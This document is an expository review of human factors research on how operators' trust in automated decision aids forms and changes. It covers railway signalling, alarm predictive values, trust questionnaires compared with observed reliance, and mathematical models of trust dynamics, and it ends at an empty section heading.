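# Operator trust in automated decision aids: how it forms, how it is measured, and why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

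## What trust, reliance and decision aids are

An automated decision aid is a machine that detects a condition, diagnoses a fault, recommends an action, or carries out a choice that a person can override. Cockpit warning lights and autopilots are examples. The operator, the person who works with the aid, must repeatedly decide whether to go along with it. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines, have explained that decision largely by the operator's trust. They ask operators how much they trust the aid and observe what they do with it, and the two kinds of evidence often disagree.

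*Impact of automation* (Balfe et al.) describes how British railway signalling moved from panels of buttons to computer screens, which in the 1980s allowed the introduction of software that sets routes by itself. The program reads the timetable, sets a path through the track for each train and works out which of several late trains should go first. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes the work of the signaller, who watches the screens and tries to keep delays down. The program doesn't show which route it will set next, so the signaller needs experience to judge when to step in. Signallers rarely switch it off altogether, and then mostly in extreme disruption. More often they disable it over one stretch of track, or set a route before the program does, and go back to watching.

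Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan (1984) defined it in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* as one in which a person uses a computer to help interpret what is happening, and gives subgoals to a computer, which then works towards them automatically. The supervisor plans, gives commands, monitors, intervenes in emergencies and learns from experience. Sheridan distinguished this from systems that only give advice, such as the early medical diagnosis programs, whose users were not short of time. Trust researchers have not kept to this distinction, and they count both a signaller and a doctor reading a computer's diagnosis as operators.

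Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a supervisor cannot check everything the machine does. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. And if a computer was installed because it weighs more factors than a human can, and does so faster, no human can verify its decisions as they come. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, whose definition of trust later researchers have widely adopted, argue that trust guides people's use of automation in such conditions, when the machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation.

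### Alerts, recommendations and automation that acts

How an operator uses an aid depends on the type of aid. An alerting system signals only when it detects a particular condition, so the operator can respond to its silence as well as its alerts. A recommending aid gives an answer for every case, such as "weapon" or "no weapon" for each image of a suitcase, and the operator agrees or overrules it. The signallers' program acts until someone stops it, so signallers use it by leaving it alone, which can look the same to an observer as not paying attention. For a self-driving car, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) proposes counting how often the driver switches the system on and leaves its steering and braking uncorrected.

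Decision aids make mistakes, and when an aid gives alerts, the type of mistake matters. A hit is an alert when the condition is present, a miss is no alert when the condition is present, and a false alarm is an alert when the condition is absent. Suppose an alarm checks a pump 1,000 times, and the pump has a fault during 10 of those checks. The alarm detects 90% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 10% of the checks when the pump is healthy.

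| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 hits | 99 false alarms |
| Silence | 1 miss | 891 correct silences |

The alarm is correct in 900 of 1,000 checks, an accuracy of 90 per cent. Only 9 of its 108 alerts, about 8 per cent, point to a real fault; this share is called the positive predictive value. Of the 892 checks without an alert, 891 are free of faults, and this share is the negative predictive value. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate (the share of checks on which there is a fault), Bayes' theorem gives the positive predictive value as hb / (hb + f(1 − b)). Because only one check in a hundred involves a fault, false alarms outnumber hits by 99 to 9, even though the detector is a decent one.

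Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that designers typically set the threshold low because they assume misses are worse, and that the frequent false alarms can then lead operators to ignore the alarm (the "cry-wolf" effect). Parasuraman and Riley (1997) also attributed much of the neglect of automation to false alarms, and noted that designers often choose the threshold without considering how rarely the condition being detected occurs.

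An operator would be right to distrust the pump alarm's alerts but trust its silence. Meyer (2004) based his analysis of warnings on this difference in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separating compliance, which is acting when the system raises an alert, from reliance, which is refraining from action or precaution while it raises none. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) had already suggested that the two might be separate dimensions of trust in warnings. In theory, compliance should depend only on the predictive value of the alerts, meaning how often they are right, and reliance only on the predictive value of the silence.

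People do not keep reliance and compliance entirely separate. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for a 3. In some blocks of trials, a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") appeared two seconds before the grid. The experimenters varied how often the cue of one colour was right, 75 or 95 per cent of the time, and held the other colour at 90. They measured how far each cue shifted the students' readiness to report a 3, compared with blocks without cues. Better green cues made no difference to the response to red ones. But when false alarms meant that red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time, the students gave the green cues no detectable weight, although 90 per cent of the green cues were correct. The students saw the green cue and learned after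 every trial whether they had been right, so the experiment differs considerably from a control room where an alarm just stays silent when it detects no threat.

### What trust is

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a human or a machine. A signaller would have little need for trust if they could foresee every route, or if a wrong route had no consequences.

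Rival definitions of trust were in use when Lee and See wrote. The most popular, from research on organisations, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Others defined it as behaviour, or as the state of risk that behaviour puts a person in. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

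In the control room, a signaller might see the program handle late freight trains sensibly for a month and believe that it will do so again. This and other beliefs lead her to trust the program, which means she has a favourable attitude towards it that is partly a matter of feeling. She then intends to leave the next junction to the program. Finally, she relies on it by keeping her hand off the trackerball, which is the only step an observer can see.

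An operator's trust in a decision aid does not always determine whether she uses it. Suppose a rail signaller trusts her route-setting program but has disabled it at one junction for engineering work. When the work ends, two trains approach before she has time to switch it back on, so she sets the routes by hand. That evening, several trains run late at another junction where, in her experience, the program sends the wrong one first. She does not trust it there and would rather set the routes herself, but there are more trains than she can route by hand, so she leaves it running.

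Reliance does not always follow trust. Lee and See list lack of time to engage the automation among the obstacles between the two, along with cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Balfe and colleagues cite experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to an unreliable automatic controller once conditions got beyond what they could manage by hand. Bainbridge reports that operators at a real plant switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She connects this with their need to keep up the skill on which their confidence and standing depended. A log of the control settings would have shown automatic control on some nights and manual control on others, depending on whether managers were there.

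This is the practical reason to use "trust" only for the attitude. A researcher who calls the behaviour trust will mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust. Self-confidence means the operator's belief that they can do the task without the aid.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Operators can use an aid too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation when one should not "misuse", and neglecting automation that one should use "disuse". They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without regard to the people left working with it. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators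 rejected the automated controllers, which put the benefits of automation at risk.

To call an operator's behaviour "misuse" or "disuse" is to judge it, and that requires a standard. Balfe and colleagues count signallers' interventions as disuse of the program. But the railway employs signallers to step in and prevent bad routings, so an intervention is disuse only if the program would have done at least as well without it.

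Calibration is how closely an operator's attitude of trust matches what the aid can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the aid's capability and distrust when it falls short, and they expect overtrust to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution if it differs clearly between a poor aid and a good one, and it is specific if it applies to particular functions or moments, as when a signaller trusts the program with punctual trains but not with late ones.

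Appropriate reliance means accepting the aid's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Good calibration does not guarantee this. An operator who correctly believes that an aid is right nine times in ten, and has nothing else to go on, will accept all its answers, including the one in ten that is wrong. To do better, the operator needs some way to tell which answers are wrong. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) give a different reason for thinking that research has concentrated too much on calibration. They argue that increasingly capable automation and flatter organisations call for a new framing of trust.

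### Words with several meanings

The original papers do not all use these terms as this report does, and the meaning of "reliance" varies the most. Meyer uses it for an operator's response when the aid is silent, while Lee and See use it for any engagement of the automation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) measures it as the share of time pilots keep the automation engaged. Some papers describe compliance and reliance as two types of trust, which treats behaviour as part of an attitude.

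"Reliability" also has several meanings. In most experiments it means the share of cases an aid gets right, here called accuracy. Engineers may also mean that the machine does not break down, but a program can run for years without a fault and still choose poor routes. Psychologists use the word for how consistently a questionnaire score measures a person, here called score reliability. Lee and See cite a scale of trust in other people that respondents took twice, seven months apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

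| Word in the source | Where | What it means there | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Meyer; Wiczorek and colleagues | Taking no action or precaution because the aid gives no alert | Non-alert reliance |
| Compliance | Meyer; Wiczorek and colleagues | Acting when the aid raises an alert | Alert compliance |
| Reliance | Ranes and colleagues | Time with the automation engaged | Reliance |
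| Compliance | Ranes and colleagues | Engaging the automation after a prompt | Reliance |
| Dependence | Patton | Any use of the automation or action on its advice | Reliance |
| Reliability | Ranes and colleagues | How well the automation performs, set at 70 or 90 per cent | Accuracy |
| Calibration | Sheridan | Agreement between the expectations of two people or machines | Not used in this sense |

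In this report, reliance means any observed behaviour in which the operator uses the aid or acts on its output, and trust never refers to behaviour. For aids that raise alerts, reliance has two forms, alert compliance and non-alert reliance.

### Why trust and reliance might disagree

Researchers have not always followed that last rule. Patton finds the idea that dependence is part of trust in Sheridan's work of the 1980s. Sheridan argued that people want to trust what they depend on, which would make trust partly a result of use. In *Automation*, Sheridan listed "user dependence" as a component of trust in a machine, but he also urged the profession to observe what people do rather than what they say they do. Patton complains that many later studies measure behaviour and report it as trust, as if the two were perfectly correlated.

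Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations between trust and dependence across people and found them quite low on average. Ranes and colleagues had 17 military aviators fly a simulated multitasking exercise with automation available. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each run predicted how much they used it. A sample of 17 was likely to reveal only a strong link, but these were professionals doing a task that resembled their own work, and one would expect a strong link if trust largely determined how much they used the automation.

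Trust scores often fail to predict reliance. Lee and See allowed for some disagreement between the two when they wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and time pressure or workload may well explain part of it. Poor measurement could explain another part, if questionnaires measure something other than trust or if a few observed choices don't reflect a person's habits. The result may also depend on whether researchers compare different operators or follow the same operator over time. An operator may rely on an aid more whenever her trust in it rises, and still rely on it less than a colleague who trusts it less.

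## What operators believe before they use the aid

Two signallers may trust the same route-setting program to quite different degrees before either has seen it set a route, because one has heard colleagues complain about it and the other has always got on well with machines. Hoff and Bashir (2015) classified the sources of such differences in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, a review of 101 papers containing 127 studies. Their model, which many later researchers have adopted, divides trust into three layers that change at different speeds.

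### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Dispositional trust, or propensity to trust, is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system and the circumstances. Psychologists measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high", from the scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). It changes over years, if at all. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) traces it to personality, culture and a person's history with technology, so a signaller who spent her first ten years working with bad alarms may distrust every later machine a little.

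Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as workload, risk, and the operator's mood and self-confidence, and can change within a shift. Learned trust is the operator's evaluation of one particular system, which Hoff and Bashir divide into initial and dynamic learned trust. Initial learned trust comes from what the operator knows before using the system, and a training day or a rumour can change it. Dynamic learned trust changes during use, sometimes from one case to the next, as the operator sees how well the system performs.

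Hoff and Bashir included studies that measured either trust or a behaviour related to it, so some of their evidence about situational trust may show only that busy operators use an aid more, not that they trust it more. This weakness in the model matters for any comparison of questionnaires with behaviour.

Researchers also cannot observe the layers separately. An operator rates her trust in an aid with a single number, and the researcher has to infer from the timing of the question which layer it mostly reflects. Miller and colleagues asked people about their trust before and during an encounter with a humanoid household robot, which approached each participant twice. People with a higher propensity to trust reported more initial trust in the robot, partly because they felt less anxious about it. Anxiety may matter less in linking disposition to trust when the machine is a decision aid,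 which does not physically approach its operator.

### Disposition and experience

In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) tested how trust based on disposition differs from trust based on experience. They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid, and asked them the same six questions about trust at different times. The early answers reflected the students' dispositions and the later ones their history with the aid, and the two sets related differently to other variables. Students also perceived the aid differently when its actual characteristics were the same, and these perceptions accounted for 52 per cent of the variance in trust over and above those characteristics. Some of that figure probably reflects answering habits, since the same students rated both the aid and their trust in it, and people who give high ratings on one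 questionnaire tend to do so on the next.

Professionals' trust in an aid is also weakly related to their general disposition to trust automation. Among the aviators Ranes and colleagues studied, each extra point on the propensity questionnaire went with 1.38 more points on the trust checklist they filled in after each run. This link was barely statistically significant (p = .047). How often the aviators said they used automation in everyday life made no detectable difference.

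Questionnaires capture only what people can report. *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues, 2013) therefore also used an implicit association test, which infers an attitude from how quickly a person sorts words or pictures into paired categories. Someone who associates automation with good things should sort faster when "automation" and "good" share a key. Participants then screened X-ray images with an aid whose errors varied in number and obviousness.

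Scores on the implicit test did not correlate significantly with self-reported propensity to trust, but both predicted trust in the aid when its performance was ambiguous, and their effects were additive. When the aid's errors were obvious, people who scored high on both measures trusted it more than the others did. Noise in the implicit test could explain the lack of a significant correlation, but a test that measured only noise would not have predicted trust. The researchers concluded that users may not be able to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do.

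Results with robots are less encouraging for the implicit test. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found a weak negative relationship between implicit and self-reported attitudes among 53 people. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which implicit attitudes were not associated with trust during the interaction.

Liking an aid may also affect how much operators rely on it, separately from trust. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave X-ray screeners simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what the screeners believed was another person. The screeners often disregarded both. Early in the task, those who liked the aid more than the human adviser relied on it more, but trusting it more made no such difference.

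### Reputation, training and stated origin

At work, operators have usually heard something about an aid before they use it. Ranes and colleagues list reports from peers and bad experiences with other automation among the reasons an operator may distrust a system before using it. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe an armed robot that the US military deployed to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. They also know of military robots that were never taken out of their boxes, often because soldiers had already heard bad things about them. Such a reputation is hard to correct because soldiers who don't use the robot won't find out whether the fault has been fixed.

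A written description can give an adviser a reputation before anyone uses it. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction With Decision Support Systems*, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) gave people descriptions of human and automated advisers, each presented as either an expert or a novice. Readers expected the automated advisers to be more accurate at both levels of expertise. They also trusted the automated novice more than the human novice, but they trusted the human expert more than the automated expert. Trust before use therefore did not depend only on expected accuracy. In a second experiment, participants screened luggage with such advisers. When the advice was right only 70 per cent of the time, they turned away from the automated expert more than from the human expert.

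What operators learn in training affects both their initial trust in an aid and how they respond to its first failure. *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) describes two driving-simulator experiments in which participants repeatedly reported how much they trusted an automated car. A malfunction temporarily lowered trust, except among drivers who had received transparent information about the system before the drive. Presumably, this information had prepared them for the malfunction.

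### The expectation of near-perfect machines

Many people seem to start out believing that machines rarely err, a belief researchers call the perfect automation schema. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes it as common among people who have neither watched a system work nor seen data on it, and gives the example of early ChatGPT users who trusted references the program had made up. The schema might explain a finding from earlier research, reported in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, that trust falls more steeply after a machine's error than after a person's. An operator who expects one error in a thousand cases has more reason to revise her view after an early error than an operator who expects one in five.

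The account predicts that people with the highest expectations will lose the most trust. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies that tested this prediction by having people work with imperfect aids and report their trust. The questionnaire measured high expectations separately from all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or not at all, and the two scores were only weakly related. All-or-none thinkers lost more trust after errors, but people with high expectations did not.

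This counts against the simple version of the account. A person who expects a lot from an aid can still tolerate a mistake if she doesn't take it as proof that the aid is broken. However, later work found that the questionnaire has poor internal consistency (its items don't correlate well with one another), and a noisy score for expectations could hide a real effect.

*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) reports an experiment in which 225 people searched 200 X-ray images for weapons with an aid whose accuracy varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy raised and lowered their trust more as the aid's accuracy changed. This looks more like attentiveness than brittle trust. The difference disappeared when the experimenters gave participants a different explanation for the aid's errors, which suggests that what people blame for errors matters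 at least as much as their initial expectations.

Low expectations may have a more lasting effect. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted participants into three groups by how their trust changed during an experiment: Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to have had lower expectations of the technology's performance beforehand. The survey covered 28 dimensions of personality and attitude, and the groups differed on seven, so one or two of those differences may well be due to chance.

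### The person, the machine and the setting

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have compared how strongly trust depends on the person, the machine and the setting. Hancock and colleagues covered only robots. Schaefer, Chen and Hancock (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, covered automation in general and found 30 studies with 164 comparisons between groups, and 16 studies with 63 correlations. In the table, r is the average correlation of these factors with trust, and d and g are differences between experimental groups, measured in standard deviations.

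| Source of influence | Hancock and colleagues, r | Hancock and colleagues, d | Schaefer and colleagues, r | Schaefer and colleagues, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Setting | 0.11 | 0.47 | Too few studies | Too few studies |

In the correlational studies that Hancock and colleagues analysed in 2011, the machine's influence on trust came mostly from its performance (0.34) and hardly at all from attributes such as its personality or likeness to a human (0.03). The person's characteristics had little measured effect, but the experimental figure for them, an average of −0.02, came from only two studies. Their effects were +0.01 and −0.88, so the average puts nearly all the weight on the first. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that people's characteristics are unimportant. They listed propensity to trust,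 self-confidence and training among the subjects that researchers had barely studied with robots, and they deliberately excluded studies of decision aids.

Five years later, Schaefer and colleagues found a different pattern. In the experiments they pooled, factors related to the person affected trust almost as much as factors related to the machine. The correlations with trust were still much stronger for the machine factors. Squaring those correlations shows that machine factors accounted for about 17 per cent of the variance in trust, and personal factors for about 3 per cent.

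These figures are not fixed shares, because they depend on how much the aids being compared differ. An experimenter who compares an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time with one that is right 95 per cent of the time will find a larger effect of the machine than one who compares aids that are right 80 and 85 per cent of the time. "The person" also combines age, mood and expertise, and an average over them is little guide to the effect of propensity to trust in particular. Hancock and colleagues noted that nearly all their studies measured trust once, after the interaction, when participants had already seen the robot perform. Before first use, by contrast, an aid's accuracy can affect trust only through what the operator has heard about it, so disposition can have more influence.

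### Propensity to trust AI aids

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The experimenters scripted its answers to fix its accuracy on each task. Before receiving any feedback, participants expected the assistant to be about 8.4 percentage points more accurate for each extra point they scored on a questionnaire measuring propensity to trust. People who knew more about AI also expected more of it.

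Participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next, although the assistant's accuracy differed between tasks. A person who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher than someone else's began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' theorem prescribes.

A standard model shows how long an initial belief can last by treating it as if it came from k imagined earlier cases, with a larger k for a firmer belief. An operator who expects accuracy m and then sees the aid get s of n cases right should expect an accuracy of (km + s) / (k + n). If one operator expects 90 per cent and another 60, each with a k of 10, and both see the aid get 40 of 50 cases right, their estimates should move to about 82 and 77 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 5, or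 to about 9 if they give each new case only half its proper weight. An operator who seldom learns whether the aid was right would keep her first impression far longer.

Propensity to trust also matters less once people have a particular piece of advice to judge. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, people with more general trust in AI placed more trust in the advice (β = 0.20) and more often intended to follow it (β = 0.23). Both links shrank substantially once the researchers accounted for how participants had appraised the advice. General trust in other people had a narrower effect. Worries about safety reduced trust in the advice more among participants who were slow to trust others.

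## How trust rises and falls with the aid's accuracy

As an operator works with an aid, she gradually bases her trust less on what she believed beforehand and more on the aid's successes and failures. In most experiments, researchers have asked about trust only once, at the end, so the results don't show how it changed. Two signallers may both rate their trust in a route-setting program at 6 out of 10 on a Friday, one after losing trust all week and the other after slowly gaining it. To see the difference, researchers have to interrupt the work and ask repeatedly.

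### The pasteurisation plant

In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) measured how trust changed while participants ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. Participants could set each of the plant's two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40, when the pump failed to respond accurately.

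Lee and Moray began with an ordinary regression, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. It showed that trust depended on how efficiently the plant turned input into output and on whether a fault had occurred. But a regression on current conditions has no memory, so they turned to time-series analysis and arrived at this equation:

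T(t) = φ1T(t−1) + A1P(t) + A1φ2P(t−1) + A2F(t) + A2φ3F(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the trial number and T(t) is the operator's trust after that trial. P(t) is the plant's performance on that trial, as a percentage of the best possible, and F(t) is the size of the fault, or zero if there was none. The fitted coefficients in the table come from Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed.

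| Term | Meaning | Fitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| φ1T(t−1) | Trust carried over from the previous trial | φ1 = 0.570 |
| A1P(t) | Effect of performance on this trial | A1 = 0.062 |
| A1φ2P(t−1) | Adjustment for performance on the previous trial | φ2 = −0.210 |
| A2F(t) | Effect of a fault on this trial | A2 = −0.740 |
| A2φ3F(t−1) | Adjustment for a fault on the previous trial | φ3 = −0.400 |
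| a(t) | Random disturbance | None |

Faults have their own terms because they reduce trust by more than the spoiled output alone would. Muir and Moray later found that even harmless faults lower trust.

Suppose φ1 is 0.6, A2 is −2 and φ3 is 0 (invented values), and performance stays constant. A fault of size 1 on a single trial lowers trust by 2 points. The operator carries over 0.6 of that loss to the next trial, so her trust is then 1.2 points lower than it would have been without the fault, and 0.72 points lower on the trial after that. If her trust had been steady at 8, her ratings would be 6, 6.8 and 7.28. If the fault persists, her total loss grows from 2 points to 3.2 and then 3.92, approaching a limit of 5.

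Trust therefore has inertia. When an aid breaks down for good, this operator's trust falls only two-fifths of the way to its eventual level on the first trial, so she trusts the aid too much for a while, just as she trusts it too little for a while after a repair. Inertia also has an advantage, because one odd error in a long good run doesn't leave her distrustful for the rest of the day. If trials were six minutes apart, like the samples behind Lee and Moray's equation, about a fifth of the trust lost to a single fault would still be missing 18 minutes after the faulty trial.

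With the fitted coefficients, trust recovers faster than the value of φ1 suggests. A2 and φ3 are both negative, so their product is positive and restores some of the lost trust on the next trial. After the smallest faults in the experiment, in which a pump was off by about 15 per cent (coded 1), trust is 0.74 points lower on the same trial but only 0.13 lower on the next. After the largest, at 35 per cent (coded 4), it is 2.96 points lower and then 0.50. A ten-point drop in performance on one trial lowers trust by a further 0.62 points on that trial and 0.22 on the next. Trust therefore recovers most of the loss from an isolated fault within a trial or two, and the small remainder more slowly. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, likewise reported that the effects of both transient and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

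The equation goes back only one trial. Raeth and Reising report that Lee and Moray tried adding earlier trials, but this did not improve the fit. Events more than six minutes old can still affect trust, because the previous trial's trust already includes their effects.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model simply adds these terms without explaining why, and that its measures of performance and faults are specific to this one experiment. The fitted equation can also give values outside the rating scale. If performance stays at 100 and no fault occurs, trust settles at about 11.4 out of 10. Applying the model elsewhere is also risky. Raeth and Reising used it to simulate a fighter pilot's trust at 12-second intervals, but acknowledged that the results would be more accurate with the original six-minute interval. They also noted that Lee and Moray's participants were inexperienced,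 and a practised operator might well react less to the latest trial.

### Trust after every recommendation

The plant produced few faults, and Yang and colleagues cite another experiment, by Manzey and colleagues, that had only one or two failures among about 20 successes. A failure may shock people partly because it is the first they have seen. Yang and colleagues therefore had 75 people work with an aid that failed often, and asked them how much they trusted it after every recommendation.

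Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. After receiving a recommendation from an "image recognition algorithm", they gave a final answer, learned whether that answer was correct, and marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but did not know its accuracy.

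Because people answered both before and after the recommendation, the researchers could separate three things that are usually confounded: whether the person knew the answer, whether the aid was correct, and the outcome of the trial.

| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
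| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |

The aid's failures changed trust about three times as much as its successes did, even in an experiment where nearly a third of the recommendations could be wrong. The other differences are smaller, and Yang and colleagues attribute them to two known biases in human judgement.

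Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when luck or other people affected that result. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two patients whom a diagnostic system wrongly places at very low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway, which reveals polyps that doctors can remove. The other cannot afford an examination and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake both times, but people may well blame it more for the second. In the experiment, when participants first chose the right picture and then received wrong advice, their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points if their final choice was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. When the advice was correct, the final result had no detectable effect on trust.

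The comparison doesn't isolate outcome bias, though, because participants chose between only two pictures, so anyone who got wrong advice and answered wrongly must have followed it. The extra 1.3 points may therefore reflect annoyance at having given up a correct answer on the aid's advice. Participants probably also followed the aid on trials when they trusted it more, which left more room for their trust to fall.

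In a contrast effect, people judge something by comparing it with what they saw just before or alongside it. Here, participants compared the advice with their own first answer. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when that answer had been wrong and by 1.2 points when it had been right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the participant's first answer had been right (5.0 points, against 4.2 when it had been wrong), but this difference could be chance (p = .07).

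Yang and colleagues take both effects as signs that operators are only partly rational. That seems fair for outcome bias, since the advice was equally wrong in both cases. The contrast effect is easier to defend as rational. A picture that the participant recognised without help was probably easy, so being right about it is weak evidence that the aid is accurate. When the aid is right and the participant was wrong, she also has evidence that it can improve on her own judgement.

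The aid's overall accuracy did not change the size of these single steps, but it did affect final trust. After the last trial, average trust was 57 in the group with the 70 per cent aid, 74 with the 80 per cent aid and 82 with the 90 per cent aid. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects trust through accumulation, because a less accurate aid fails more often. As a rough calculation from their averages, suppose each success adds 1.5 points and each failure takes away 4.3. Over ten trials, trust would fall by 2.4 points with a 70 per cent aid, rise by 3.4 with an 80 per cent aid and rise by 9.2 with a 90 per cent aid. Gains and losses would cancel out at an accuracy of about 74 per cent.

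### A model in which experience steadies trust

Steps of constant size cannot go on for long, because trust in the 90 per cent aid would soon reach the top of the scale. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which the steps shrink as experience accumulates. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences with the aid and β for bad ones. Each success adds an amount ws to α and each failure adds an amount wf to β. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

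α / (α + β)

In the model, trust follows a beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1, and this fraction is its mean. The totals before first use represent what the operator already believed. If ws and wf both equal 1, this becomes the formula in which a first impression counts as k imagined earlier cases. Guo and Yang extend that formula by letting a failure weigh more than a success.

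In another example with invented values, α starts at 6 and β at 2, ws is 1 and wf is 3. Trust begins at 0.75. If the aid fails on the first trial, trust falls to 6/11, or about 0.55. If the aid instead gets 45 of its first 50 cases right, the totals become 51 and 17, and trust is again 0.75. One more failure then lowers it only to about 0.72. The same error lowers a new user's trust by about 0.20 and an experienced user's by about 0.03. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, a fault of a given size always has the same effect.

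As experience accumulates, the starting totals matter less and less. If the aid is right a share r of the time, trust settles at

r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf)

which for the invented values and an accuracy of 90 per cent is 0.75. Whenever failures weigh more than successes, trust settles at a number below the accuracy. The final ratings in Yang and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern: if trust had settled by the fortieth trial, failures that weighed between 1.4 and 2 times as much as successes would produce them. One shouldn't conclude that everybody trusted the aid too little, because a trust rating of 75 does not mean that the person expects the aid to be right 75 per cent of the time.

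Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. A detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time helped them, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, the model used that person's first ten ratings, a new rating every tenth trial, the detector's successes and failures, and patterns in the other 38 people's data. Its predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model, which Guo and Yang had adapted to use only the aid's record of success. The error of Guo and Yang's model grew to 0.085 when it received a rating every 25 trials instead of every ten. The model therefore estimates trust well between ratings, but it still needs some ratings from the operator.

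The model predicted some people's trust poorly. Four people, the disbelievers, almost always reported very low trust, whatever the detector did. Others, the oscillators, reported trust that rose and fell in ways the detector's record could not explain. Later research compared the personalities of these two groups with those of the Bayesian decision makers, the people whose trust the model predicts well.

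The model also treats the aid's accuracy as constant. An error from last year counts as much as one from this morning, which makes sense for a fixed detector but not for a program that has just been updated. Because only the total numbers of successes and failures matter, their order does not affect the final level of trust.

### When the aid gets better or worse

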